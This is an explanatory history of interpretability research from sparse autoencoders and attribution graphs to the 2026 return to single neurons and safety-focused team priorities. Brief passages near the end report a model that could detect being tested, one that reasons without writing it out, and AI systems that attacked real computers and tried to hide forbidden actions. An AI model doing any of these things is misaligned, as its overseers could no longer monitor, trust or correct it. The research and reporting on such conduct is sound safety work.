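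The penalty favours explanations that use few features. In the example with three directions, feature B produces the activations $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Describing them by the two units takes two numbers whose absolute values add up to 1.37, while describing them by direction B takes one number, 1. The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too weak. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the best strength for B is 0.95 instead of 1.

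*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, it found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers set that feature to a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge.

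There is direct evidence that this line of work started from the mixed units of 2017. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced the 2023 paper, gave two examples of why single neurons were unsuitable units of analysis: a language-model neuron active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and the vision unit for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and Shan Carter, both founders of Distill, co-wrote the paper with others.

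Methods for interpreting features had changed less than methods for finding them. Researchers still looked at the inputs that activated a feature most strongly and came up with a description. Language models soon took over much of that work. They wrote descriptions and then used them to predict activations, a quick, automatic version of the prediction test that Borowski and colleagues gave to people.

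### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic used a related kind of feature to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. The researchers trained sparse features to stand in for the model's layers of neurons and imitate those layers' computation. For a given prompt, they then held fixed how much the model attended to each earlier word. This made each feature's effect on the next equal to its activation multiplied by a weight, and the effects could be added together. An attribution graph maps the strongest of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

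This removes the saturation problem that gradient methods had in 2017, at least inside the substitute model. Faithfulness now depends on whether the substitute reaches its answer the same way the original model does, which it might not. Researchers therefore checked important steps by changing features in the original model.

One traced example concerns invented facts. Claude has a group of features for declining to answer, which are active by default. When the model recognizes a name, features for familiar things suppress them. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan played, but declines when asked the same about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the features for familiar things during the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess. This supports the explanation that Claude invents some answers because it recognizes a name but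 knows nothing else about the person.

The researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes. Even for short prompts, a graph captures only part of the computation, and the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours to understand. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, since the method holds attention fixed.

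### Random networks and simple baselines

The randomization tests of 2018 checked whether a saliency map changes when a network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. In January 2025 researchers applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders. They randomized the weights of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. A separate language model described the features and tried to predict from each description which texts would activate the feature. Its average scores for the randomized models were close to those for the trained ones.

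This failure differs from that of the 2018 X-ray map, which looked almost the same for a trained and a random network. In 2025 the features of the two networks could differ, but the usual scores didn't distinguish them. Text is full of things that occur rarely and have obvious names, and a random network passes much of this structure along. An autoencoder trained on a random network can therefore find a feature for the word "cat", which is easy to describe but which the network didn't have to learn. Some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation, but a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found them.

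Comparison with simpler methods was harder on the autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the activations with fitted weights. The researchers trained each detector on one set of requests and tested it both on similar requests and on different ones, including attempts to trick the model:

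| Detector | Similar requests | Different requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor even on the training data | Poor |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

A probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the probe needed. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority. A month earlier, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and their colleagues had compared the two approaches on 113 data sets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, where they expected autoencoders to help. Autoencoders did better on some data sets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

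The winning baseline, a linear probe, was the same kind of classifier TCAV had used in 2017. Like TCAV, it depends on concepts chosen in advance, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding things that nobody was looking for, which the DeepMind experiment didn't test.

Another way to measure what an autoencoder misses is to replace the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the autoencoder failed Gabriel Goh's replacement test by a wide margin.

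### The return to single neurons

By 2026 some researchers thought the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata retrained GoogLeNet at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn. Hardly any units in the original's last layer had made sense to him, but 99 to 100% did in the new version. He thinks the old design trained its last layers badly and weak tools made the result look worse.

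He also looked again at the unit for cats and cars and decided that it detects V-shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is the most useful of these examples because a detector of animal faces should respond to it. Still, "pointed" is a flexible description, and he chose it by looking at the pictures, so it needs the same kind of check as "fur" did for unit 143.

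The claims about language models rest on several measures that aren't comparable:

| Network | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A written description accounts for over half the variation in a neuron's activation | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, counting positive and negative activations separately | About 90%, in a preliminary audit |
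| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 | A description distinguishes text that activates a neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |

In *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz warned against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. He also worried that a neuron with a clear meaning could play an unexpected part in combination with others.

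The last row comes from a more detailed companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The study also used descriptions of neurons, written by AI agents, to imitate those neurons. The imitations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, the pieces of words that the model reads. This last test is a form of activation maximization that uses a description instead of a gradient.

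Most of this evidence concerns strong activations, roughly above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Success there may not predict success on the rest, as Zimmermann and colleagues found for vision units. Tigges and colleagues can answer this better than the vision researchers could, because their first experiment suggests that weak activations have little effect on the model. But removing them all still has some effect, and an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a rare and important input. Telling active text from random text is also an easy test, because the description "religion" would pass it whether the neuron responded to the Gospels or to religion in general.

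In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Whether a unit looks polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. The image experiments of 2017 could hardly have revealed this, because they studied only what activated a unit.

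The case that made mixed units famous no longer supports superposition well, but superposition may still occur elsewhere. Cammarata's strongest evidence is about one vision network, and Elhage and colleagues' small networks do store more features than they have units.

### The main teams in late 2026

The two largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they would work directly on problems that matter for making very capable AI safe. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wanted each project to have a measurable task connected to a safety goal. His example was research at Anthropic on a model that could detect when people were testing it, where adding a simple direction to the activations had worked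 better than more complex methods.

Anthropic followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a full account of how networks work, but now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computers and try to hide forbidden actions.

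Neither team has dropped the older tools entirely. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders valuable. The startup Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is the most optimistic about understanding whole networks, but it also does practical work. In November OpenAI chose it as one of four outside assessors, and its researchers will use model internals to monitor and debug training, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

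These priorities are closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand that explanations be tested in use than to *Zoom In*'s search for true statements about circuits. The intended users are now mostly safety researchers, so experiments on real tasks are easier to arrange than they were with radiologists. Researchers can score a detector of harmful requests and compare it with a baseline, but they usually can't do this for an investigation of an incident, because nobody knows independently what the model was computing when it acted. Such investigations still need controls with a known answer, such as the auditing game that Olah's team played.

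Comparison with ordinary baselines is probably the biggest improvement since 2017. Most of the saliency and visualization papers compared a new method with others of its own kind, and few examined whether the task needed explanations at all. In the December 2017 debate, LeCun argued that careful testing could suffice, which was in effect a demand for comparison with ordinary baselines. The DeepMind team made that comparison and published a result unfavorable to its own method.

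### Other lines of descent

A history that runs from Distill to circuits and then to autoencoders leaves out a good deal, though it is easy to tell because the same people appear throughout. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that people use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. In the strictest technical sense, the research must make a causal claim about how a model works. A looser sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also name a community that grew up around AI safety, or the whole of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the confusion over the word came from a divide between the newer community and an older one in language processing, which had already studied the internals of language models for years.

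The idea that features are directions owes as much to work on words as to work on images. By 2013 researchers had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", and Elhage and colleagues cite this as one reason to treat features as directions. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a sum of vectors for each meaning. They described the meanings as being in superposition and separated them with sparse coding, before *Zoom In* (2020) and the sparse autoencoders of 2023.

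The autoencoders also have other origins. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published shortly before Anthropic's paper, treats the task as sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied in 1997 in connection with vision in the brain. It also cites a 2021 study that had applied dictionary learning to a language model. Someone could therefore have arrived at the same method without having seen the unit for cats and cars.

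The case for a single line of descent is weakest for controls. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested linear probes much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps with permuted labels. They assigned each word a random label and checked whether a probe could still learn the labels. If it could, its success on real grammar was little evidence about the language model. Their concern came from language research, where people were already asking whether a probe finds knowledge in a model or learns the task itself. The two tests may be similar only because both groups had the same problem.

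Saliency research also influenced mechanistic interpretability by routes other than Distill. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Some of these gradients are very noisy, as they were in saliency maps of photographs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens partly by clustering activations and discarding the clusters that gave poor results. They also replaced the ordinary backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 to explain image classifiers.
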